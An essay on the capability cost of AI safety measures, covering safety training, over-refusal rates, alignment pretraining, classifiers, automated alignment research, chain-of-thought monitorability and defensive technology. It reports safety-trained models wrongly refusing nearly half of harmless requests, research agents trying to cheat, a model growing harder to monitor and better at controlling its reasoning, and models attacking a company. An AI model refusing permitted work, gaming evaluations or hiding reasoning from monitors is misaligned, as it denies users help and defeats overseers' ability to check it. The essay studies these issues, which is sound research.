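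Some of the early assistants leaned so far towards harmlessness that they recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues think this happened because refusing is easy to learn and hard to improve on. People had marked only the worse answer in each harmful conversation, so the assistants never learned to give a better reply than a refusal, such as explaining why the request is harmful. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help partly solved the problem. Larger models were also better at judging helpfulness and harmlessness together, and were less sensitive to the exact mix of data. At least part of the conflict between the two therefore depended on how the team had collected its data and how large the models were.

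### Larger losses in reasoning models

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, found much larger losses in reasoning models. They started with s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by giving an ordinary Qwen model extra training in reasoning. They then trained it on 1,000 examples of harmful requests and refusals, going through the set five times. In one dataset, SafeChain, the model reasons at length before it refuses, while in the other, DirectRefusal, the reasoning is always the same short sentence, "I should not answer this question!"

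The team tested each version on AIME, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH500 (500 mathematics problems). To test safety, they asked each version 1,000 harmful questions and had another model judge the answers.

| Version | AIME | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Qwen model | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4% |
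| After SafeChain as well | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal instead | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8% |

The safety tax was 7.09 points with SafeChain and 30.91 with DirectRefusal. DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before it was trained to reason. Training on eight chips took about ten minutes with DirectRefusal and about 15 with SafeChain, so a developer who considered only computing time would have chosen the dataset with the much larger safety tax.

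The SafeChain version scored more than 15 points higher than the ordinary Qwen model because of its earlier reasoning training, not its safety training. The reasoning training had also made the model much less safe. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) likewise concluded that leading reasoning models are often no safer than other language models, and sometimes less safe.

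Results varied between models too. On GPQA, a reasoning model from DeepSeek lost only 1.01 points after training on SafeChain, perhaps because another DeepSeek model had written the reasoning in that dataset. A third model, LIMO, lost 8.08 points, but this wasn't a trade-off because it became no safer, with harmful answers going from 29.5% to 30.5%. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that safety examples with shorter reasoning can give a better trade-off.

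These experiments probably overstate how much capability a careful developer would lose. Huang and colleagues trained their models to imitate fixed examples after all other training had ended, and they say the results may not carry over to reinforcement learning. Their safety measure also counts some mild answers as harmful. One of their example questions asks for a Spanish swear word, and refusing to answer it does not obviously make a model safer.

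### The measurements of 2026

Newer methods have brought the average loss of general ability close to zero in some experiments. Sun, Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning on safety and general tasks together, and adjusted each safety update to interfere with reasoning as little as possible. They tried this on three small versions of DeepSeek's R1 model. The average score on five general tests rose by 1.45 points in the 1.5-billion-parameter version, fell by 0.68 in the 7-billion version, and rose by 0.49 in the 14-billion version. The 7-billion version's average on the safety tests rose from 44.0 to 92.8. For the full R1, with 671 billion parameters, they compared safety scores with scores on one general test, MMLU, which covers knowledge of many subjects. The model's MMLU score fell from 86.63 to 85.29.

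The paper's abstract describes this as "effectively eliminating the safety tax". That's nearly right for average scores, but the average for the 7-billion-parameter version obscures a fall from 39.76 to 33.73 on one of the two programming tests, which a customer who wanted the model for programming would have noticed. Small gains on three of the other tests made up for less than half of that fall.

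Wrongful refusals are a bigger omission. The original 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.67% of a set of harmless requests, many of which look harmful at first glance. After safety training it refused 47.67%, and adding harmless examples to the training brought this down to 22.33%. The safety scores published beside the near-zero loss match those of the version that refused almost half, so the model that kept its general ability was also the one that refused the most harmless requests.

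The version with harmless examples refused about 18 percentage points more of the requests in these tests than the original did. How much this matters depends on how often users send similar requests. If one request in 100 is similar, the model will wrongly refuse about an additional 0.2% of all requests. For a service that helps nurses with questions about overdoses, where perhaps 30 in 100 are similar, the increase is about 5 percentage points.

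Sun, Zhang and colleagues found that standard safety training still clearly reduces a model's general ability. They trained two chat models, Llama with 8 billion parameters and Qwen with 7 billion, on safety data in two rounds. The average of six general scores fell by 6.3 points for Llama and 5.1 for Qwen. With the team's own method, which removes the part of each safety update that seems likely to damage general ability, the losses were 1.4 and 1.9 points. The method needed more computing time, however. In a comparison using only the first round, it took 2 hours 56 minutes, against 1 hour 49 minutes for plain safety training.

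These results suggest that a careful developer can probably keep the average drop in general test scores to a point or two. They don't show that frontier models can be made safe with almost no loss of capability. Both companies' chat models had already had some safety training, so the experiments measured only the effect of adding more, and the largest model tested dates from early 2025.

### How a real loss disappears

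A developer can easily hide a loss in ability by choosing which test results to publish. After the standard two rounds of training, Sun, Zhang and colleagues' Llama model fell by only 2 points on MMLU, but by 24 on IFEval, which measures how well a model follows instructions. Publishing only the MMLU result would be accurate but would hide the larger loss. A test can also be too easy to reveal a loss. If the original and safer versions both answer nearly every question correctly, the safer one may still have lost ability that the test doesn't require. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis that found 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks had become poor at telling the best models apart.

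An average can also hide a loss of capability. Sun, Zhang and colleagues report an "average gain" of 33.98% for Qwen after the two rounds, although it did worse on all six general tests. The figure averages the percentage changes on those six tests and four safety tests. One safety score rose from 16.0 to 65.8, an increase of 311%, which accounts for 31 of the 34 percentage points. The team does warn readers to look at the separate scores as well.

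Safety scores can also rise without any safety work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gave each of dozens of models a capability score based on general tests, and found that scores on many safety tests closely followed it. Suppose a small model scores 50 on a test of truthfulness, and a larger one scores 60 before safety training and 62 after it. The developer can announce a 12-point improvement in safety, but safety training accounts for only two of those points. Comparing the same model before and after safety training avoids this mistake. But if the safety test mostly measures capability, even that comparison won't show a real trade-off between the two, because safety training that makes the model less capable will lower both scores.

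A new method looks better when it is compared with a weak one. If it loses ten points, its developers can say it cuts the loss by two-thirds compared with DirectRefusal, even though SafeChain lost only seven. The new method might still be better than SafeChain, which left far more harmful answers than DirectRefusal, but a reader needs the safety and capability scores for all three to judge. The fairest comparison is with the best existing method at a similar level of safety, tuned with the same care.

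A large model may not respond to safety training the way a small one does. Bai and colleagues warned against generalizing from small models in 2022, because their small models lost ability and their large ones gained it. The effect doesn't always change steadily with size, either. When Sun, Zhang and colleagues gave one round of safety training to Qwen models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, the scores for following instructions fell by 5.4, 3.3 and 7.0 points. Judging by the two smaller models, the largest should have lost less. The smallest model's score even fell on a safety test about stereotypes, from 94.4 to 79.3, while the largest model's rose.

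### What a delay costs

Delay doesn't show up in a before-and-after test, because the developer loses ground only relative to its rivals. Suppose two developers are level and improve at the same pace, and the length of task their models can complete doubles every $D$ days. If one of them loses $d$ days, the length its model can manage, as a share of its rival's, is

$$2^{-d/D}.$$

If the length of the tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, or about 122 days, a developer delayed by six weeks has a model that can handle tasks $2^{-42/122} \approx 0.79$ times as long as its rival's can. When the rival's model can handle a ten-hour task, the delayed developer's can handle one of about 7.9 hours.

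Four months is a reasonable recent estimate of the doubling time. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024 and about every 196 days since 2019. It later corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, so 89 days may be too short. Anthropic gave a doubling time of roughly four months in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. If the doubling time is between 89 and 196 days, a six-week delay leaves a developer at 72% to 86% of its rival's task length.

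The same formula allows a rough comparison with other losses. Suppose a safety measure needs 5% more computing in a training run that normally takes 90 days. With no spare chips, the run takes 4.5 days longer. A one-point loss on a test is harder to convert, because it depends on how fast the leading models are improving on that test. These are the results for a four-month doubling time, with made-up rates of improvement:

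| Loss | Equivalent delay | Share of rival's task length |
|---|---|---|
| 5% more computing | 4.5 days | 97% |
| One point, on a test where leading models gain three points a month | 10 days | 94% |
| One point, on a test where leading models gain one point a month | 30 days | 84% |
| Six weeks of waiting | 42 days | 79% |

The six-week delay is the largest loss here and the hardest to make up. A developer can rent more chips to cover the extra computing, for about \$15 million on a \$300 million run, but it can't recover the lost time that way. Handling 79% of the task length doesn't mean providing 79% of the value, because a customer whose longest job takes two hours may not notice the difference, while one with a nine-hour job may switch to the rival.

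The effect of a delay also depends on whether it holds up the next training run. A developer that keeps training its next model while it tests the current one stays six weeks behind at each release. If testing holds up the next run, the delays accumulate, and after three of them the developer is at about 49%. But a developer that started two months ahead would still be ahead after a single six-week delay.

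The calculation assumes that the doubling continues and that the rival never pauses for testing, and both assumptions are uncertain. By May 2026 the strongest models could complete tasks of about 16 hours, and METR considers its measurements above that length unreliable, so the current doubling time may be much shorter or longer than four months.

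## Lowering that cost by technical means

Once a developer knows how much capability a safety measure takes away, it can look for a way to get the same safety while losing less. Researchers have found such ways at almost every stage, from the training text to the filters around the finished product. But OpenAI's most capable model is harder to monitor than the one before it, and keeping a model's reasoning readable may take away more capability than any other safeguard discussed here.

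### Protecting general ability during safety training

Safety training can damage a model's general ability because safety and ability depend on the same parameters. Sun, Zhang and colleagues reduced the damage with orthogonal gradient projection. The method is easiest to picture in a model with only two parameters, where any change to the model can be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper.

Training reduces a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly. The gradient of a loss points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each training step moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. Suppose the safety loss has gradient $s = (1, -2)$ and the loss on general tasks has gradient $g = (3, 4)$. An ordinary safety step of size 0.1 changes the parameters by $-0.1s = (-0.1, 0.2)$. The safety loss falls by about 0.5, but the general loss rises by about $3 \times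 (-0.1) + 4 \times 0.2 = 0.5$, so the model gets worse at general tasks.

Projection removes the part of $s$ that lies along $g$:

$$\tilde{s} = s - \frac{s \cdot g}{g \cdot g}\,g = (1, -2) + 0.2 \times (3, 4) = (1.6, -1.2).$$

The new step is $-0.1\tilde{s} = (-0.16, 0.12)$, at right angles to $g$. The general loss now changes by $3 \times (-0.16) + 4 \times 0.12 = 0$, and the safety loss still falls by about 0.4. The model gets four-fifths of the safety improvement without losing general ability, at least for a small step.

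How much of the improvement remains depends on the angle between $s$ and $g$. If $s$ pointed directly away from $g$, nothing would be left and the model couldn't learn the safe behaviour. That is less of a worry with billions of parameters, because there are many other directions to move in. The team protected two directions, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, and needed only 100 to 200 examples to estimate each. They recalculated both every few steps because the gradients shift as the model changes.

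The gain is clearest on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Two rounds of ordinary safety training lowered the Qwen model's score from 64.3 to 51.9, but with projection it was 64.0. Llama's score fell from 67.3 to 43.3 with ordinary training and to 57.7 with projection. Projection hardly changed the average of the four safety scores, which was 87.8 with it and 88.4 without it for Qwen, and 80.0 with it and 79.7 without it for Llama.

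The older remedy is to mix general examples into the safety training. This took over an hour longer than projection in the first round, and it weakened the safety training. After both rounds, Qwen scored 73.2 with mixing and 97.1 with projection on StrongREJECT, a test of how models respond to harmful requests.

The paper's "average gain", which mixes safety and general scores, is again a poor guide. Projection raised Qwen's average gain by 8.8 percentage points, but about 7.5 of those came from SimpleQA, a factual recall test on which its score rose from 0.5 to 3.0 out of 100. Some safety scores also fell. On WildChat, which uses real conversations, Llama scored 59.4 after ordinary safety training and 45.8 with projection, both far above its original 15.8.

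Projection protects only the abilities that the chosen examples represent. With helpfulness examples alone, much of the loss in factual recall remained. The calculation is also an approximation that holds only for small steps.

### Teaching good conduct during pretraining

Developers usually leave alignment until after pretraining, when a model has already been trained on a lot of text about how AI systems behave. Much of that text, in both novels and research papers, describes AI going wrong. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model learns to behave badly from such text, and whether better examples would help.

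The researchers compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One learned from ordinary text, and another from text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two also learned from synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, showing AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. In the good examples, the AI often considered a harmful action and then rejected it.

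The team then asked the models 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned answer. One question puts the model in charge of designing its successor. It can give the successor the goals its developers specified, or secretly give it the model's own. These are the shares of misaligned answers before any further training:

| Pretraining text | Questions the added documents were based on | Questions from other sources |
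|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad conduct added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of good conduct added | 9% | 6% |

The right-hand column is the better evidence, because the team wrote no documents for those questions. Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI. The effect persisted after all the models had gone through the same chat and safety training. With a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned answer 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with good examples.

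Oddly, after that training, the model previously exposed to text about bad conduct did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away when a model has been exposed to it early, but nobody seems to understand the process well yet.

The safety tax was between two and four points. After all training, the ordinary model averaged 49 on seven general tests, and the model trained with good examples averaged 45. Adding the examples only in the last 1% of pretraining raised that average to 47 and kept alignment nearly the same, with 15.2% misaligned answers compared with 13.2% when the examples were used throughout. This makes the method much more practical, because a developer can apply it to an existing model instead of repeating the whole run. Even these small models took about 20,000 chip-hours each to train.

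Tice and colleagues call the tax minimal, which seems a little generous. Training on good examples throughout lowered the model's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning from 66 to 55, and adding them late lowered the MMLU score from 53 to 47. Some of these drops may be due to chance, since the team lacked the resources to repeat the runs.

A choice between two answers also reveals little about what a model would do in a long task with real tools. The experiments left out reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which frontier developers now use heavily and which might gradually remove the effect. The added documents didn't prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely.

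### Cheaper filters

A developer can also leave the model as it is and have separate classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, check what goes in and what comes out. Anthropic built such a system to block help with harmful requests, particularly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported its costs, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gave those of its successor in 2026:

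| | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Refusals | 0.38 percentage points more than without it | 0.05% of harmless requests |

Most of the saving in computing comes from checking in two stages. The first classifier needs very little computing because it reuses calculations the model has already made. It screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second classifier that needs much more. If the second check added 40% to the computing for an exchange, the first added 0.5%, and one exchange in 100 looked suspicious, the average increase would be $0.5\% + 0.01 \times 40\% = 0.9\%$. Two stages also reduce wrongful refusals, because a false alarm in the first check only sends the exchange to the second. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the technical paper on the new system, reports that it needs a fortieth of the computing of a version that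 runs the second check on every exchange.

The two columns aren't strictly comparable. The 2025 refusal figure is based on only about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, while the 2026 figure comes from a month of traffic to a different model. Anthropic estimated the extra computing using traffic to a third model. Still, these differences can't easily explain a fall in extra computing from about 24% to 1%. A developer who rejected these filters in 2025 because of the extra computing could no longer give that reason in 2026. The saving applies to filtering a fairly well-defined kind of harm, though, and a filter for weapons questions can't detect an agent quietly exceeding its instructions.

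### Using AI to do the safety research

Few people can develop these methods. Wen, Qiu and colleagues argue in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the shortage of researchers' time holds alignment back. Their AI agents outperformed human researchers on one open problem, how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) gave agents the wider task of mitigating ten failures, including deception, flattery, unsupported claims, leaks of private information and power seeking. For each failure, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, wrote a method, and used it to train a small open model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the model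 on several safety tests and rejected any method that clearly reduced general ability.

Each method's score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. A method that raises a model's result from 60 to 90 out of 100, for example, closes 75% of the gap. The best method for each failure closed between 26% and 96%. For all ten failures, the best method also improved the model's result on a test that the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large.

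The researchers also paid 28 people with AI safety experience to propose methods. The participants had up to eight hours and produced 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception on average, while the human proposals closed 20%. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

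Chen and colleagues rightly avoid treating this as a direct contest, because the people couldn't try their ideas and improve them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favours lucky ones. Comparing costs is probably more useful. An agent costs about \$4 an hour in model charges, so five of them cost at most \$960 for 48 hours. One person at \$150 an hour costs \$1,200 for eight hours. The chips for training are extra, but at these prices a laboratory can afford to test far more ideas than its staff could work through.

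Some of the safety tax probably remained, although Anthropic's summary says the agents improved safety "without degrading capabilities". In the full report, scores for following instructions fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The methods still passed the capability check because each test was too small to reliably detect a drop of less than roughly 11 to 13 points. Any one of the falls could be chance, but if the methods had no real effect, the probability of all ten scores falling would be about one in 1,000. The true probability is higher because the experiments shared test questions and some models.

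According to a monitor that read their work, the agents also tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). None of the methods the researchers reported came from those attempts.

In a further experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version had closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The best method used only about 2,400 examples. But Sonnet had been improving the model against this same kind of audit, so the score may overstate the improvement.

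### If capability lowered the cost of safety

These experiments suggest that a more capable model might make the next one easier to align. Capability and safety would then conflict less over time, and a developer that limited capability would also limit one of its safety tools. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examines whether models can speed up alignment research as they already speed up the building of their successors.

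Faster research isn't enough by itself, because more capable models may also need more safety work. Suppose each generation needs $r$ times as much safety work as the last, and AI makes that work $a$ times as fast. The time it takes is then multiplied by

$$\frac{r}{a}.$$

If the work doubles and AI makes it three times as fast, the time falls by a third. If AI makes it only 1.5 times as fast, the time rises by a third. Nobody knows how much the work would grow for frontier models, or how much AI would speed it up. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. Their agents had tests to optimise, but no comparable tests for failures that no one has yet learned to measure.

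AI also makes safety less burdensome only if people can trust the research it does. An agent that can improve a model's scores can also try to fake the improvement, as a few of these agents did. Anthropic was fairly confident that its monitor had caught most of the cheating because the agents' written reasoning still tended to show signs of it, but later models' reasoning may not.

### Monitorability

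On hard problems, a reasoning model uses its written reasoning, or chain of thought, as working memory, so a person or another program can often see what the model is trying to do before it does it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers at several leading companies and institutes, called this a unique but imperfect opportunity for safety. The written reasoning also helps after an accident. When several of OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators relied heavily on the models' reasoning to work out what had happened, one policy expert told Kahn (2026) in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…*.

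OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured how much reading a model's reasoning helps a monitor. In its 13 evaluations, a monitor had to work out, for example, whether a model had used a hint or cheated on a programming task. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the reasoning did much better than one that saw only actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor.

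Several ordinary ways of improving a model push against this:

- A limit on the length of reasoning rewards a model for writing less of it down.
- Reinforcement learning can steer a model away from lines of reasoning that tend to end in low rewards, even if nobody penalises the reasoning itself.
- A larger model can do more of the work in its internal calculations before it writes the next word.
- Some new designs save computing by doing part of the reasoning without words.

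OpenAI used a design of the last kind, recurrent depth, in GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. An ordinary model runs its calculations through a stack of layers once for each token it writes. A model with recurrent depth repeats some of the layers several times before it writes anything, so nobody can read the steps in between. Kahn reports that in some studies this gave the same performance with 50% to 90% less computing. Hidden reasoning is also harder for competitors to copy, which gives developers a second commercial reason to adopt the design.

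If the savings in those studies carry over to frontier models, a developer that rejects recurrent depth altogether to keep its model's reasoning readable needs two to ten times as much computing for the same performance. But a developer may be able to use a little recurrent depth safely. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had limited the technique so that Astra's reasoning stayed readable, and *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* judges that OpenAI probably used fewer loops than would have been useful. If so, OpenAI gave up whatever the further loops would have added.

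A developer can also use a smaller model and let it reason for longer. OpenAI calls the drawback of doing this a monitorability tax. Suppose a large model needs 10 units of computing per token and solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, while a small one needs 2 units per token and takes 8,000 tokens. The small model uses 16,000 units instead of 10,000, or 60% more, and the customer may wait longer for an answer, but it produces eight times as much reasoning to inspect. In OpenAI's experiments, this approach made models easier to monitor and slightly less capable, though the researchers trained each model only once.

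In December 2025, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not materially reduce monitorability. The finding rested on two training runs, and OpenAI warned that much larger runs might turn out differently. In March 2026 it published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, which treats this lack of control as reassuring because a model that can't shape its reasoning is less able to hide anything in it.

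Astra is less reassuring on both counts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that it is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, better at controlling its written reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information there. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that control rose from 16.1% to 60.9%. According to the model's documentation, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, monitorability was significantly lower at most output lengths, so Astra writing less doesn't fully explain the decline.

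OpenAI also found that Astra was better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. Astra may have misbehaved half as often, but a monitor that misses more misbehaviour also raises fewer flags. If a model misbehaves 100 times, a monitor that catches 90% of cases raises 90 flags, while one that catches 45% raises 45, even though the model's behaviour is the same. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra behaves better, including tests of whether it stays within its authority, so the improvement may well be real, but flag counts become weaker evidence of it as monitorability declines.

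Most of the evidence that Astra could escape monitoring came from tests in which researchers pushed it to do so, and OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in Astra's reasoning. OpenAI now monitors all tool use by Astra's customers, at what it calls "significant compute cost". It is therefore spending more on monitoring, though each hour of monitoring may reveal less than before.

Researchers disagree about the cause and about what will happen next. Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for reasons other than the new architecture. Astra and Sol differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show how much of the decline came from recurrent depth. Several of the critics Kahn interviewed were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. People on both sides had signed the 2025 position paper (TNW, 2026), so the disagreement is among people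 who value monitorability.

This is stronger evidence for a real conflict between capability and safety than the losses from safety training. A better training method can restore a model's score for following instructions. But if the most efficient way to reason doesn't use words, developers will have to give up some of that efficiency for as long as they need to read the reasoning. They could escape the conflict by learning to read a model's internal calculations directly. The low-compute probes in Anthropic's filters do a little of this, but detecting a suspicious request is much easier than tracing a model's plan.

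### Signs that a cost has only moved

A safety measure can seem to have few drawbacks because the developer hasn't tested for them. The most common sign of this is a gain that disappears on new tests. When Chen and colleagues let their agents optimise for a single safety test, the improvement didn't carry over to others, so they normally used three to five. Even that wasn't always enough. When they told one group of agents to find more original ways to reduce flattery, the winning method scored at least as well as the usual ones on the tests it was built for, but worse in an open-ended audit. A developer should set aside some tests that aren't used to design or choose the method, and replace any that are later used that way.

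A gain may also vanish at larger scale. The experiments with projection stopped at 8 billion parameters and those with pretraining at 6.9 billion, far below the size of frontier models. Chen and colleagues still found improvements in separate runs on models of 32 and 72 billion parameters. OpenAI's experience is a warning, though, because its reassuring result about monitorability was only nine months old when Astra came out. Developers need to repeat the measurement on each new model, since a trend can change from one generation to the next.

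Gains are hardest to check when a model works alone for long periods. The pretraining study asked single questions, and the audits of the automated researchers' methods lasted at most five turns of conversation. If an agent has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of doing something seriously wrong with each action, it has about a 1% chance of doing so at least once in a job of 100 actions and about an 86% chance in a job of 20,000. Real failures may grow faster than this if one bad action leads to another. Working in groups may add to the problem, since a study summarised by Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. A developer that wants to sell an agent for week-long jobs therefore has to test it on jobs of that length, which takes time that a competitor may not spend.

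## Building protective technology first

The harm a new capability can do depends partly on what defences exist when it arrives. A model that can help someone design a virus is less dangerous in a country that can spot an outbreak within days and make a vaccine within weeks. Differential technology development is the strategy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, so that protection arrives first, whatever the overall pace of invention.

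### Bostrom's proposal and later versions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that if a technology is feasible and could make a lot of money, probably nobody can prevent its development, at least when it needs no rare materials or large factories. An imperfectly enforced ban may be enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but with self-replicating machines a single breach could be fatal. People have some influence over how fast each technology develops, and sometimes over which comes first. So Bostrom proposed delaying dangerous technologies and accelerating beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies.

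Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks this is too dismissive of bans. He suggests that an imperfect ban can still help, just as he benefits from having locks on his house that won't stop a determined burglar. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, reviews attempts to restrict technologies from margarine to blinding lasers. He finds that bans can work when the equipment is large and visible, few people want the technology, or a single body makes the decision. They tend to fail when the technology is cheap, portable and in demand. Frontier AI shares features with both groups, because training needs enormous data centres but anyone can copy published weights.

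Sandbrink and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned Bostrom's suggestion into a principle for funders and governments: use the ways in which one technology reduces the risks of another, by changing their relative timing. They had three kinds of protection in mind:

- Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself, as refusal training does to a chatbot.
- Defensive technologies reduce the harm without modifying it, as better air filters would in an epidemic.
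- Substitutes do the same job with less risk, as solar panels do for a coal-fired power station.

Solar power is also the best evidence that deliberate effort can bring a technology forward. Sandberg reports that the price of a panel falls by about 20% each time the total number shipped doubles. After ten doublings, the price is about 11% of the original ($0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$), so early purchases made later ones cheaper. The peer-reviewed version of the Sandbrink paper, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), concludes that people can sometimes foresee a technology's effects and sometimes change its timing. This claim is modest, and the strategy works only when people can do both at once.

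Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gave the idea a political purpose in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He called his version d/acc, for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential acceleration. He wanted better air filtering, rapid vaccines, secure operating systems and tools for spotting scams, because people who can protect themselves have less need for a powerful authority. Bostrom had listed surveillance among the technologies worth promoting, but Buterin feared that surveillance combined with AI could keep a dictatorship in power forever.

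The objection that Buterin found most compelling came from AI safety researchers. If very powerful AI is only a few years away, there isn't time to build all these defences, so society also has to slow the dangerous work. In his revision, *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) considered legal liability for harm, and a way to cut the world's computing power temporarily if liability wasn't enough. He suggested extending liability to the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks into, which would give hospitals, laboratories and cloud companies a strong reason to secure it. He regarded both measures as stopgaps, because what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

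### From a danger to a date

In practice the strategy comes down to four steps:

1. Name the dangerous capability.
2. List whatever would blunt it, including measures that have nothing to do with AI.
3. Estimate when the capability will be widely available and when the protection will be in wide use.
4. Move money and people to whatever would close the gap.

The gap is

$$G = t_{\text{protection}} - t_{\text{danger}},$$

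and people are exposed while it is positive. The date that matters for protection is when people use it, which can be long after someone invents it. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with electronic locks to prevent unauthorised use. Sandberg notes that the military resented the locks and took years to adopt them properly, and may have set the codes to all zeros.

Encryption is a more encouraging case. A large enough quantum computer could break nearly all the encryption now in use, and cryptographers have known this long enough to develop replacements and start introducing them. The danger was specific and the remedy acts on it directly. Sandberg expects the strategy to work best under those conditions, and less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to foresee. AI is about as general as a technology can be, so the entry for step 1 needs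 to be narrower, such as "an agent that can break into a hospital's network without expert help".

Markets won't necessarily pay for protective technology. Nielsen (2023) points out in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that safety is often a public good, so companies supply too little of it. But a protective project needs only one willing funder. If ten funders each have an independent 20% chance of backing it, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%. The same arithmetic applies to a harmful project, which can go ahead even if nine of the ten funders reject it.

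### A case with dates: software flaws

AI that finds flaws in software can help attackers exploit them or defenders repair them. Suppose that in January 2027 widely available models can reliably do hacking jobs that take an expert four hours, and that breaking into a typical company takes an expert 32 hours. If the length of the jobs models can do doubles every four months, roughly the recent rate for AI tasks in general, they will be able to break into a typical company after three doublings, on 1 January 2028.

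Suppose also that by 1 July 2027 defenders have an AI system that finds the same flaws and writes the repairs. Software companies take 30 days to check and release a repair, and the share of machines without it then halves every 60 days. Reaching nine machines in ten takes another $60 \times \log_2 10 \approx 199$ days. These dates are made up, but they show where extra effort would help:

| Plan | Nine in ten machines repaired | Attack capability widely available | Result |
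|---|---|---|---|
| No extra effort | 15 February 2028 | 1 January 2028 | Exposed for 45 days |
| Check repairs in 5 days | 21 January 2028 | 1 January 2028 | Exposed for 20 days |
| Install repairs twice as fast | 8 November 2027 | 1 January 2028 | Ready 54 days early |
| Give defenders the model three months before everyone else | 15 February 2028 | 1 April 2028 | Ready 46 days early |

The table leaves out a better repair-writing model because most of the delay comes from installing repairs, not writing them. Automatic updates and replacements for old hospital equipment would do more good. Being "ready" is also relative. If a million machines run the software, 100,000 are still open to attack at that point.

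The plan is also fragile. If the doubling time is three months instead of four, the attack capability arrives on 1 October 2027. Companies that install repairs twice as fast are then exposed for 38 days, and those that make no extra effort are exposed for 137 days.

Attackers probably gained more than defenders in 2026, since they can use a new model the day they get it. AI can also help defenders. In August 2025, at the final of a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software and repaired 43 of them. The most striking event of 2026 was the July attack on Hugging Face, but one attack can't show the overall balance, partly because quiet repairs don't make the news as successful attacks do.

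### When safety research advances capability

Safety research is supposed to be the protective technology for AI itself. But a method that makes a model safer may also make it more capable, or easier to sell, and so bring the danger forward. Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika proposed a test for this in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022): does the work improve safety relative to general capability? If it brings protection forward by $a$ months and the danger forward by $b$, the new gap is

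$$G - a + b,$$

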